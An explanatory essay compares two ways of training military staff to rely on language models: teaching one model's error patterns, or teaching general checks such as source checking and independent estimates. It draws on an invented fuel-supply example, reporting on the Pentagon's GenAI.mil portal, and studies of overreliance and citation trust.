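# Training Military Staff to Rely on AI: One Model's Error Patterns or General Checking Habits

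## The choice between teaching one model's errors and teaching general checks

A military staff is the group of officers and civilians who gather information for a commander, work out options and write the orders that follow. Much of this work is reading and drafting, and staffs now give part of it to language models, AI systems that produce text in response to written requests. A language model can condense a stack of reports in seconds, but it also makes mistakes. The mistaken passages read as smoothly as the correct ones, so staff have to learn when not to believe the model. One kind of training teaches them the known failure patterns of the model in service, and another teaches checking routines that work with any model.

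### A supply estimate from forty reports

Suppose a logistics officer has to tell her commander how many days the force can run on the fuel it holds. Forty units have each sent a report of a few pages, with fuel on hand, daily use and remarks. She uploads all forty to a language model and asks for a supply estimate, the staff document that compares what a force has with what it will need. The draft lists 480,000 litres on hand and daily use of 80,000 litres, or six days of supply. It includes a table of forty rows and cites a unit report for each claim.

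The case is invented, but suppliers have this use in mind. An OpenAI official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) suggested that logisticians at the large US regional headquarters could use the product for "reconciling supply and maintenance updates". GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for such tools, accepts uploaded files and can base its answers on them, as MeriTalk reported when the Marine Corps adopted the portal.

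Now suppose the draft is wrong because the model counted eight units twice when it added up the fuel on hand, although every row of the table is correct. The real total is 400,000 litres, enough for five days.

An officer who has learned error cues may catch this quickly. An *error cue* is a feature of a task or output that suggests a particular model is likely to be wrong. Her course taught her that this model miscounts across long tables, so when she sees forty rows, she spends two minutes copying the column into a spreadsheet and gets 400,000. She has not opened any of the unit reports, and her training gave her no reason to.

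An officer with verification habits instead relies on checks that work with any model. A *verification habit* is a checking routine that the user carries out without being prompted, whichever model produced the output. Before she reads the draft, she makes an *independent estimate* of the answer. She skims five of the reports, finds that a typical unit holds about 10,000 litres of fuel and burns about 2,000 a day, multiplies both figures by forty, and estimates that the fuel will last about five days. The draft's figure is six days, so she has a reason to investigate. She then does *source checking*, which means opening the material the draft is based on and testing whether it supports the claims. One sentence in the draft lists a fuel convoy for Thursday and cites an engineer battalion's report, but that report doesn't mention a convoy.

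The second officer finds an error that the table cue would not have revealed, but her check takes perhaps half an hour and gives only a rough figure. If the model had counted only one unit twice, the total would have been 410,000 litres, and an estimate from five reports could not have exposed the difference, although the spreadsheet would have.

### Ways to rely badly on a draft

Both courses aim for *calibrated reliance*, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In the example, this means keeping the figure for daily use, which is correct, and rejecting the total and the convoy. An officer can accept the right number of outputs and still accept the wrong ones. Suppose a draft has fifty statements, forty-five of them true, and she accepts forty-five and rejects five. Her acceptance rate matches the model's accuracy, but if the five she rejects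 are true, she has made ten mistakes, because five false statements go into the briefing and five true ones are left out.

*Overreliance* is accepting wrong outputs, as when the officer tells the commander that there are six days of fuel. *Underreliance* is rejecting or ignoring correct ones. Suppose the draft also contains a correct warning that one battalion will run out of generator filters in two days. The officer, having just found the faulty total, no longer trusts anything else on the page and leaves the warning out. Her decision may look prudent, but the battalion still loses its generators. A course that covers only a model's failures could plausibly lead officers to reject correct outputs in this way.

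*Automation bias* is the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own search for information. An officer who used to read all forty reports and now reads only the draft shows this bias even when the draft is perfect. When the draft is flawed, the bias leads to one of two errors. In a *commission error*, the user follows wrong advice from the system. For example, the officer postpones a resupply because the draft wrongly shows six days of supply. In an *omission error*, the user misses a problem because the system did not point it out. The thirty-first report might say that water has got into a storage tank and that some of the fuel may be unusable. If the draft leaves this out, the officer never learns of it.

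Omission errors are hard to catch with either kind of training. The draft contains no false sentence to notice, so an error cue helps only if it concerns the task itself, such as a warning that this model tends to drop remarks from long inputs. Opening the cited reports doesn't help if the draft never cites the thirty-first. Skimming a few reports to form an independent estimate gives a little protection. An officer who picks five of the forty reports at random has a one in eight chance of reading the thirty-first.

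### From specific lessons to general ones

The two officers are at opposite ends of a scale that ranks lessons by how many systems they apply to. "This version miscounts across long tables" may be true of only one version of one product. A weakness shared by several versions from the same developer is slightly more general. Failures common to most language models are around the middle. The missing convoy is an example of one such failure, the invented reference, which is a citation to a source that does not exist or does not contain the claim. An officer who learned about invented references while using Google's model has learned something useful about OpenAI's, even if the two models differ in how often they produce them. At the general end are source checking and the independent estimate, which do not depend on a language model and should also be applied to people's work, such as a tired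 captain's supply estimate.

The more general a lesson is, the less guidance it gives on where to look. An officer who has learned the table cue can go straight to one column, while one told to "check the sources" has forty reports to go through. Most of the disagreement over which training to prefer is about how to weigh a lesson that applies widely against one that shows staff exactly where to look. That depends on how fast the models change and how much time the staff has.

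Advice ranging from general to model-specific already circulates among GenAI.mil's users. Lopez (2025) reported in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, the day after the tool opened, that it reminds users to double-check everything it provides. This advice is completely general, but it lacks the routine needed for a verification habit, and an officer who double-checked everything would save little time by using the tool. A defence official was more specific when he told Nextgov that he liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "more, like, text-based work". Error-cue training would give this kind of informal knowledge about particular models a firmer basis.

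A third suggestion, between these two, is to compare several models' answers. With three developers' models on the portal, users can get "a first, second and third opinion", according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. This might work well for the fuel total, because a second model may not count the same eight units twice. It should work less well for weaknesses that the models share, because all three drafts could agree and be wrong.

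Lessons from the middle of the scale can also go out of date, though probably more slowly. In its launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the Department of War claimed that grounding answers in Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", meaning fluent statements with no basis in fact. The Department gave no figures, and web search can't help with a fuel total that exists only in forty unit reports. But if invented references do become rare, an officer trained to expect one on every page will start to reject genuine ones.

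### Why the models keep changing

US military staffs do not keep one model for anything close to ten years. If they did, they would have time to study that model's errors and teach them to every newcomer.

The first chatbot widely used by U.S. military staff was NIPRGPT, which the Air Force Research Laboratory released in June 2024 for unclassified work. Some 700,000 people across the Pentagon used it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The Air Force never publicly disclosed which models it used, though they reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The lack of disclosure alone would have made error cues hard to teach, because each cue is specific to one model and most users could not have known which model they were using.

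GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with a single product, Gemini for Government. The Air Force then gave NIPRGPT's users about three weeks to move and no tool for exporting their work, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. It shut the service down on 31 December, Executive Gov reported.

Gemini changed within months. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reported on 27 April 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash had been added. A Google executive said in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) that the company's commercial customers had received 3.1 Pro only eight weeks before the military did. A *model update* replaces the model behind a tool with a new version or with another developer's model. An officer who learned her cues on the winter's Gemini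 and switched to 3.1 Pro in the spring went through a model update, although the name on her screen was still Gemini.

On 31 August 2026, according to MeriTalk, the Department added two more products, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, a version of xAI's model sold under the name Starshield AI. (An earlier MeriTalk item listed an xAI product as already available, but the Department did not announce Grok's launch until August.) The model behind ChatGPT Mil was already due to be replaced at launch. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*) that the product ran on a version called 5.4 Terra and that GPT-5.6 Terra would follow "soon".

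Models can also be withdrawn for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. The Pentagon had also planned to offer Claude. DefenseScoop reported that Anthropic insisted on contract terms prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk and ordering its products off national security systems. A federal district judge ruled against the government in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, according to BusinessToday's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Any unit that had collected error cues for Claude could no longer use them.

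More turnover is likely because the Department of War wants it. Its release on Grok listed "eliminating vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier, among the benefits. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, plans further models and versions for higher classification levels, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). Nextgov reported that users had built more than 100,000 AI agents on the portal by April. These are programs in which a language model carries out a task without a human instruction at each step. An officer who gets her draft from a colleague's agent may not know which model wrote it.

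Many people are affected, though the published counts do not all measure the same thing. Google's executive claimed 500,000 users in the first week and a million within a month. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than one million unique users in February 2026, and a Pentagon official spoke of 1.3 million active users in April. On 12 June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). He was probably counting everyone who had ever logged on, since the Department of War said that same month that 1.6 million people had used the portal at all. The total was almost 1.7 million by 2 July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026), and just over 1.7 million on 31 August, out of more than three million personnel.

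The latest figure, which Graham (2026) reported on 24 September in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, is a weekly count. If the Department counts people the same way in its weekly and cumulative figures, the cumulative total must also have passed two million. A course for that many people takes a long time to write and deliver, and the model it describes may no longer be in use by the time the last class is taught.

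### Four tests for comparing the training

The most obvious test is whether a lesson still holds after the model is updated. If the new version adds up long tables correctly, the officer who was taught to recheck them wastes two minutes on each draft, which is tolerable. It is worse if the new version has a different fault and she doesn't look for it because she trusts that check. The steps of source checking stay valid after an update, although officers may stop following them if the new model seems better.

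*Transfer* means applying what was learned in training to a task or system that the training did not cover. If the same officer moves from fuel estimates to summaries of intelligence reports, there may be no long table for her cue to apply to. She can still open the sources. Making an independent estimate transfers less easily than it seems to, because she relied on knowing roughly how much fuel a unit holds, and she may not have similar knowledge of the new subject.

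Training time includes preparing the course as well as teaching it. An officer can learn a cue from a single slide, but someone has to find that cue first by testing the model. Because the portal has three developers, someone must also compile three lists of cues and keep them current. A verification habit doesn't require these lists, but it does take practice, because an officer who knows to open the sources may still not do it at four in the morning.

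The remaining consideration is decision speed, since checking adds time before the commander can act. One of the Pentagon's AI agents cut the time needed to write a spot report, a short message about an event in progress, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, its developer said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. If an officer then spent ten minutes checking sources and making her own estimate, she would use up more than half of the 18.5 minutes saved. A two-minute check for the one error this model is known to make would leave 16.5 of those minutes, provided the model has not changed.

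## Teaching people where one model fails

An officer knows to spend two minutes rechecking a long table only because someone has already found that her model miscounts across long tables. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) divides this kind of training into four stages. First, an instructor gives the model questions with known answers and sorts its replies into right and wrong. Second, he looks, usually with software, for groups of wrong replies that have something in common, and describes each group in words. Third, each description becomes a piece of advice, such as not to use the model for linear equations in one variable, and users practise applying it. Fourth, a test measures whether they now rely on the model more sensibly.

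### Which errors are worth teaching

Sorting needs questions whose answers somebody can check. A logistics staff might use last year's supply questions, since it now knows the true totals. If none of the questions include a long table, the staff won't find out whether the model has trouble with them.

Suppose the staff asks its model 200 such questions and gets 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Thirty of the questions involve a table of more than thirty rows, and the model gets 18 of these wrong and 12 right. Stringham and colleagues judge a candidate cue by its *coverage* and its *error ratio*. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that occur in cases the cue marks. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of right ones in those cases.

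Coverage = wrong outputs under the cue ÷ all wrong outputs = 18 ÷ 40 = 0.45

Error ratio = wrong outputs under the cue ÷ right outputs under the cue = 18 ÷ 12 = 1.5

The long-table cue would therefore warn an officer of 45% of the model's errors. An error ratio of r equals an error rate of r / (1 + r), so a ratio of 1.5, or three wrong answers for every two right ones, is an error rate of 60%. Here is how the cue compares with two others the staff might consider, again with invented figures.

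| Candidate cue | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of more than thirty rows | 18 | 12 | 45% | 1.5 |
| Any arithmetic | 36 | 114 | 90% | 0.32 |
| Dates written as a day of the year | 4 | 1 | 10% | 4 |

A warning about arithmetic covers nearly all the errors, but an officer who followed it would distrust 150 answers, 114 of which are right. The date cue is very reliable when it applies, but it would catch only four errors in 200 questions.

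The right thresholds for error ratio and coverage depend on the work. Stringham and colleagues point out that an error ratio of 0.33 (one wrong answer in four) may be too low to warrant a warning in some settings but high enough in medical diagnosis. For their own tests, they chose a cutoff of 0.5 (one wrong answer in three) and set no minimum for coverage.

They applied this cutoff to MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems labelled by which of 49 skills they require, such as adding fractions with different denominators. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo had five skills with an error ratio of 0.5 or more, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. Among Anthropic's Claude 3 models, Opus had four, and Sonnet and Haiku had seven each. These counts leave out one skill on which the researchers recorded no right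 answers, because its error ratio would have distorted the comparison. That exclusion is odd for teaching, because a skill that a model always gets wrong is about the best cue an instructor could use.

The number of lessons depends heavily on the model. A GPT-4o user has one lesson to remember and a GPT-3.5-turbo user has five, but the GPT-4o user would get no warning for almost 89% of that model's errors. If better models make fewer errors and scatter them more widely, error cues will become easier to learn but protect people less. Two models are too few to establish this. An instructor could also lower the cutoff to get more cues, but that would produce more false alarms.

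A fixed cutoff can also select too many cues. On the mathematics part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, all five subjects passed the cutoff for GPT-3.5-turbo and together covered all of its errors. The resulting advice would be to avoid the model for mathematics altogether, which doesn't require five separate cues. A cue is more useful when the model's error rate under it is well above its error rate elsewhere, but the error ratio alone doesn't show this difference.

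### What is known about newer models

GPT-3.5-turbo dates from the first wave of chatbots and GPT-4o from 2024, so both lists of cues are too old to teach today. Several studies from 2026 examine how newer models fail. They categorize errors differently and don't report coverage or error ratio as defined above, but some of their figures allow a rough comparison.

The most useful evidence comes from *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026), which tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a DeepSeek model, on 363 tasks set in conversations of varying length. Saban grouped the tasks by which models failed them. In one group of 21 tasks, many of which involved recovering from an earlier mistake or handling several topics at once, GPT-5.4 failed 99% of the time and the other four models never failed. In another group of 162 tasks, mostly set late in long conversations, all five models failed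 every time.

Multiplying each group's size by GPT-5.4's failure rate in that group gives about 219 failures across the six groups. The long-conversation group accounts for 162 of them (74%), and the group specific to GPT-5.4 accounts for less than a tenth. On these figures, an officer would gain much more from a warning about long conversations than from anything specific to her model, and the warning would also apply to the other four models.

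The estimate is rough because 96 of the 363 tasks fall outside the six groups. Saban also built the groups from the pattern of passes and failures, which partly explains the uneven failure rates within them. Five strong models all failed 162 tasks, so the marking may have been strict. Still, the result suggests that lessons from the middle of the scale, about failures many models share, could cover more errors than lessons about one model.

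*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests two slightly later models by having them run simulated experiments and then state the physical law behind them. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 30 of 55 runs and GPT-5.5 failed 20 of 55. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 summarise each failure and then assign it to a single category, even where two weaknesses were involved. This is a quick version of the first two stages, but fifty failures are too few to support a list of cues well, and Claude Opus 4.7 classified its own failures as well as GPT-5.5's.

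In a larger study, *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) sorted about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 types. The models they compared individually, mostly from 2024, differed in their mix of errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku was more prone than the others to logic errors, and Mixtral 8x22b, an open model from the French company Mistral, was more prone to calculation errors.

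The second most common type of error overall was leaving out something the task required, and all the models in the comparison did it. In the fuel example, not reporting the water in the storage tank would be an error of this type.

### Putting the errors into words

An instructor can't teach a class about a group of errors until someone can describe it. Stringham and colleagues tested whether software can describe such groups by checking if it would rediscover failure patterns they already knew about. Two of their methods showed a language model the wrong answers, in one case with right answers for contrast, and asked for a description. The other two first converted the questions into lists of numbers, so that similar questions lay close together, then picked out clusters with many errors and described each one.

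A language model scored each description from 1 (no match with the known pattern) to 5 (a perfect match). The simplest method was to hand over all the wrong answers and ask what they had in common, and it scored nearly 4 for several models. IntegrAI, one of the clustering methods, never scored above 3.25. When the researchers read the descriptions themselves, they found that those scored 3 often left out something important and could mislead.

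For example, the software described the model's weakness as fraction arithmetic, "especially addition and subtraction", when its weakness was actually multiplying and dividing fractions. That description scored 2, and anyone who learned it would check the wrong problems.

A description of a model's errors can also name the right topic without identifying the cause. On three tests meant to be hard to reason through, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that about 44% of errors had little to do with reasoning and were mostly technical slips, such as miscalculating, miscounting or leaving out a required element. If an instructor labelled such errors "physics questions", officers would learn to be careful with physics, even though the model is just as likely to make the same slip in a fuel table.

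In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by grouping errors by how the model failed. Their software notes what went wrong on each failed question before clustering the failures. It then pairs failures at the edge of a cluster with the most similar questions that the model got right, to find where the weakness stops. An instructor could use these pairs directly, because knowing that the model is wrong on a table of forty rows and right on a table of fifteen is more helpful than a general warning about tables.

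The error rates in these tests may far overstate how often a model would fail on ordinary staff work, because the software was searching for questions the model would fail. Grok 4.1 Fast, for instance, failed between 35% and 47% of the questions, depending on the test.

### Early results with images and text

According to Stringham and colleagues, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to carry out all four stages. It used IntegrAI to find and describe the groups in two experiments, one with images and one with a language model.

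In the first, participants had to say whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition system. In each lesson, they answered for one photograph and learned whether they and the system had been right. They then saw the larger group the photograph belonged to, with a description, accuracy figures, more examples and advice on whether to use the system's answer. At the end, participants repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

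Participants who had the system's help but no lessons were right 77.2% of the time, slightly less often than people working alone. Those who had taken the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, a statistically significant gain, and answered faster, taking 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8. Each group had about 50 people.

It is less clear that the error cues were responsible for the benefit. Some of the descriptions were vague, such as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions", which fits almost any road photograph. Another group, which saw no descriptions and practised with feedback on examples chosen by a different method, reached 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the two trained groups is small for samples of this size, so much of the benefit may have come from practice with feedback.

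In the second experiment, participants could see GPT-3.5-turbo's answers and one-sentence explanations while they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The lessons made no difference. Participants who took them were right 74.4% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those who didn't.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model was far better at the questions than the participants were, and its explanations sometimes included expressions of uncertainty, which already served as a warning. A third possible reason is that a card listing the model's accuracy in various subjects had already provided most of the benefit. Everyone in the experiment had received this card, whether or not they had lessons, so the lessons had to improve on it.

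### The 2025 study of predicting failures

Stringham and colleagues suspected that the test was partly to blame. The test measured whether the person and the model together got the right answer, but a participant could learn exactly when to distrust the model and still be unable to answer any better herself. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a different measure. Participants said for each of 20 questions whether they would use the model, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions from the 2023 study and went through the same 20 questions again.

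Of the 20 participants, 18 got better at predicting the model's failures. The average score rose by 0.88 standard deviations, and researchers usually call an effect size above 0.8 large. A gain of that size would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0009).

The study had no control group that answered twice without a lesson in between, so it can't separate the effect of teaching from the effect of seeing the questions again. But I doubt repetition alone explains the largest changes. On questions about global facts, accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.87, and one of the descriptions covered that subject.

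The scoring also makes the improvement hard to interpret. The researchers mixed in five questions that matched none of the descriptions, and participants got credit for recognising that no description applied. Nobody could do that before seeing the descriptions, so accuracy on these questions was zero in the first round. It rose to 0.63 in the second. If these questions were a quarter of the total and counted towards the overall score, as seems likely, they alone would have raised that score by about 16 percentage points. Participants with a graduate background in computer science gained 11 points on average, and the rest gained 20. Much of the improvement could therefore come from participants learning what was on the list rather than learning when the model fails.

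The participants were also unusual. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends after a pilot with six paid online workers, only two of whom the researchers trusted to have understood the task. People without a computer science background improved more. That is encouraging for military staff, who mostly don't have one either, but the comparison splits 20 people into two groups. Even after the lesson, the weakest participant judged only 25% of the questions correctly.

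### Cues that misfire

In four subjects, participants got worse at predicting the model's failures. Accuracy fell most, from 0.64 to 0.12, in moral scenarios, which are questions that ask for a judgement on someone's conduct. Participants predicted failure 16 times before the lesson and only three times afterwards.

None of the descriptions mentioned moral scenarios, but one stated that the model usually gets sociology questions right. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied this advice to moral questions because the two subjects seemed related. But the card from the 2023 study listed GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy as 86% in psychology and sociology and 44% in moral scenarios. If this explanation is right, the lesson created overreliance.

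The opposite seems to have happened with machine learning, where accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.08, and with school statistics, where it fell from 0.50 to 0.31. Participants had learned that the model tends to fail at mathematical questions, and they probably counted both subjects as mathematical. They then predicted success less often, even though success was the right prediction, so the lesson led to underreliance. Computer science resembled none of the descriptions, and accuracy there stayed at 0.33. Each subject had few answers, and the researchers inferred participants' reasoning from their predictions, but the explanation fits all four subjects it covers.

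A staff officer could easily make the same mistake. If her course taught her that the model is reliable on fuel, she might trust it on ammunition, where the reports use different units and the model does badly. Misapplying advice about a model's strengths is riskier than misapplying advice about its weaknesses, because it leads the officer to skip a check. It would help to teach where each cue stops applying, using near-miss pairs like those Huang and colleagues collect, and to include practice cases that no cue fits.

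Teaching people where a model fails might also lower their trust in it overall. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five went wrong. They then had the participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Those who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21.

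If the tool had kept up its earlier record, using it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. People bid less when the tool made more errors, but the drop was smaller than its record justified, and they undervalued the most reliable version most. They may have bid too little partly because they doubted they could write a good request, which they also needed to win. Bids didn't differ significantly by whether the errors fell on simple or complex diagrams. The experiment didn't test whether people can learn to distrust a tool on some tasks and trust it on others, and Anthis and colleagues call for studies of how easily people learn an error pattern. Until someone runs them, it seems sensible for a course to show a model's successes alongside its failures.

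### Predicting an error and correcting it

A participant who rightly distrusts the model still needs a better answer. On the MMLU questions in the 2023 study, people working alone were right 52.8% of the time and the model 72.9%, so distrusting the model would often have left them worse off.

If a cue has an error ratio of r, the model is right in 1/(1 + r) of the cases the cue marks. Suppose the user's own accuracy on those cases is h. Replacing the model's answer with her own improves accuracy only if h is greater than 1/(1 + r), or equivalently, if r is greater than (1 − h)/h. For someone who is right 52.8% of the time, r must be above 0.89.

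A cue at the cutoff of 0.5 falls well short of that. The model is right on two in three of the cases the cue marks, so a participant who followed the cue and answered those cases alone would see her accuracy on them fall from 67% to about 53%. On moral scenarios, where the model's accuracy was 44%, she would gain about nine points by answering alone if she did as well there as on the other subjects. Mozannar and colleagues took people's own accuracy into account by looking for groups of questions where it differed from the model's. One of their lessons advised people to use the model's answer on marketing questions, where the model was right 92% of the time and people 40%. With a gap that large, even a perfect sense of the model's weaknesses would improve the final score on few questions.

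The officer with the fuel table is in a much better position. With a spreadsheet she will almost always get the total right, so h is close to 1 and even a low error ratio justifies the two minutes. If her cue concerned the model's reading of enemy intentions, she might have no better reading of her own. Stringham and colleagues leave open how to guide people who know they shouldn't use the model but can't do the task without it. On a staff, she could pass the question to the intelligence section or brief the passage as unconfirmed, and a course on error cues would have to teach those options too.

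## How source checking and independent estimates work

An officer who knows that a passage is doubtful still has to find out what is true, and verification habits address that problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that get users to weigh the evidence for themselves and those that teach them how reliable the system is. Source checking and independent estimates both belong to the first group.

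### Checking a draft against its sources

The officer can't check everything, so she first picks out the claims that would change the commander's decision if they turned out to be false. In the fuel draft, these include the total on hand, the daily use and Thursday's convoy, because they determine when the force needs a resupply. An error about the engineers' new location probably wouldn't change the decision.

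Checking statements at random would be a poor substitute for choosing them by importance. If five of a draft's fifty statements are false and she checks ten at random, she has a 69% chance of finding at least one false statement, but on average she will find only one of the five. She might learn that the draft is unreliable, but most of the errors would probably remain. If she chooses by importance, she will still miss errors in the claims she doesn't check.

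Next she opens the original file for each source, because the model may misquote it. This exposes references to nonexistent documents and dead links. A real document with a plausible title passes this step even if it is unrelated to the claim.

She then tests whether the source supports the claim by asking whether someone with only this document would have to accept the claim. The engineer battalion's report fails because it doesn't mention a convoy. A harder case would be a report that the battalion had *requested* a convoy for Thursday. The unit, the day and the subject would all match, but the report wouldn't establish that a convoy was coming.

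This test doesn't catch the double counting, because each of the forty rows agrees with its report even though the total is wrong. She has to redo the sum to find the error.

Finally, she looks for what the draft left out by starting from the sources instead of the draft's citations. She can compare the reports with a list of the units in the force, which would reveal a forty-first unit that never reported. She can also read the remarks in reports the draft hardly uses, where she would find the mention of water in the storage tank. This step has no clear stopping point, so a tired officer may well drop it first.

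A faithful summary of a false report passes all four steps. If a battalion overstated its fuel, the figure in the draft will still match the source. Staff could find the error only with evidence from outside the reports, such as the depot's delivery records or a call to the battalion.

A small study gives some idea of how much checking helps. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people used ChatGPT to answer three questions each, first as they liked and then with suggested follow-up prompts. In 11 cases they reached the right answer even though ChatGPT's was wrong, and in seven of these they had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer until opening the sources.

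Participants checked sources in 30 instances, four of which still ended in ChatGPT's wrong answer. Challenging ChatGPT with prompts such as "Try again" seems to have helped less. Only three of 47 answers went from wrong to right in the second round, although most had been right to begin with.

### The physician study

The most detailed evidence on whether people can judge a citation comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a tool called CORA that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook. A language model answers from the passages CORA finds, and the tool lists the passages used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each took 16 multiple-choice questions, giving 736 responses. For each question, they answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether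 each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 improving and one getting worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their response to CORA's advice depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported it.

| Situation | Desired response | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
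|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | Adopt CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | Keep own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

With perfectly calibrated reliance, all four figures would be 100%. A citation that seemed to support CORA's answer made physicians more willing to follow it, whether the answer was right or wrong. When CORA was wrong and a citation seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

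The physicians' judgements of the citations did help indicate whether CORA was right. When most of the physicians rating a question found a supportive citation, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. The table also covers 219 responses in which either CORA or the physician, but not both, was right at first. CORA was right in 84% of those with a supportive citation and 67% of those without. If the physicians had taken CORA's answer every time, they would have got 171 of the 219 right, rather than the 141 they did.

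A supportive citation is decent evidence when the model is usually right, and on average these physicians deferred too little. But checks are mainly meant to catch the model's errors, and when the model was wrong, the apparent support did harm. An officer who replaces her own correct fuel figure with a wrong one that has a citation makes the same mistake the physicians made in those 15 cases.

The 35% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who doubted her own answer may have been more likely both to rate a passage as supportive and to switch answers. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from a second look at the question.

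### How a citation can stand in for a check

Chanda and colleagues think the physicians often mistook a passage on the right topic for one that proved the answer. A passage can cover the right disease and drug but lack the fact that settles the question. The physicians also had little to test the passages against, since the instructions barred them from consulting textbooks or colleagues. An officer who reads only the passages a model cites has the same problem. The same search supplied both the answer and the citations, so if it missed the decisive document, the citations won't include it.

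Many people don't read the passages. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a website that returned answers from GPT-4 with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though they trusted answers with valid citations more than those with random ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

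Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (just under 10%), although they could see a citation's web address by hovering over it. A citation lets readers check an answer, but a busy reader can easily assume someone already has.

Participants who checked more also trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues interpret this to mean that people monitor what they don't trust. If they are right, people left to themselves will mostly check passages that look doubtful rather than fluent ones with neat citations. This is a good reason to choose which claims to check by their importance to the decision rather than by how suspicious they seem.

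Other supporting material may be no better at exposing errors. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Visual explanations of the advice didn't remove the effect.

### Making an estimate before reading the draft

In an independent estimate, the officer commits to her own answer before she sees the model's draft, so the draft can't influence it. Psychologists have long used a similar sequence to study advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it as an initial prediction, the AI's advice and a final decision. For staff work, it helps to add a step in which the officer explains any difference between her answer and the model's.

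She begins by writing down a figure and a range. Suppose the five reports she opens show 8,500, 9,000, 10,000, 10,500 and 12,000 litres on hand. The average is 10,000 and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the units differ, is about 1,370. If she picked the five at random, the usual 95% range for all forty units is

40 × (10,000 ± 2.78 × 1,370 ÷ √5 × √(35 ÷ 40)) ≈ 400,000 ± 64,000 litres

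The factor 2.78 allows for the small sample, and the last square root allows for her having already read five of the forty reports. The range runs from 336,000 to 464,000 litres, which would last between 4.2 and 5.8 days if daily use is 80,000 litres. Few officers will calculate this at their desks, but a rougher range serves the same purpose. She needs one to tell whether a draft that gives six days should surprise her.

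Writing down a range also preserves an officer's doubts. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), when nothing was at stake, access to AI advice reduced the share of answers in which people suspended judgement by 16 percentage points and reduced accuracy by 18 points. Adding stakes didn't significantly change either effect. An officer who has already written "can't tell from these reports" can compare that note with a confidently worded draft.

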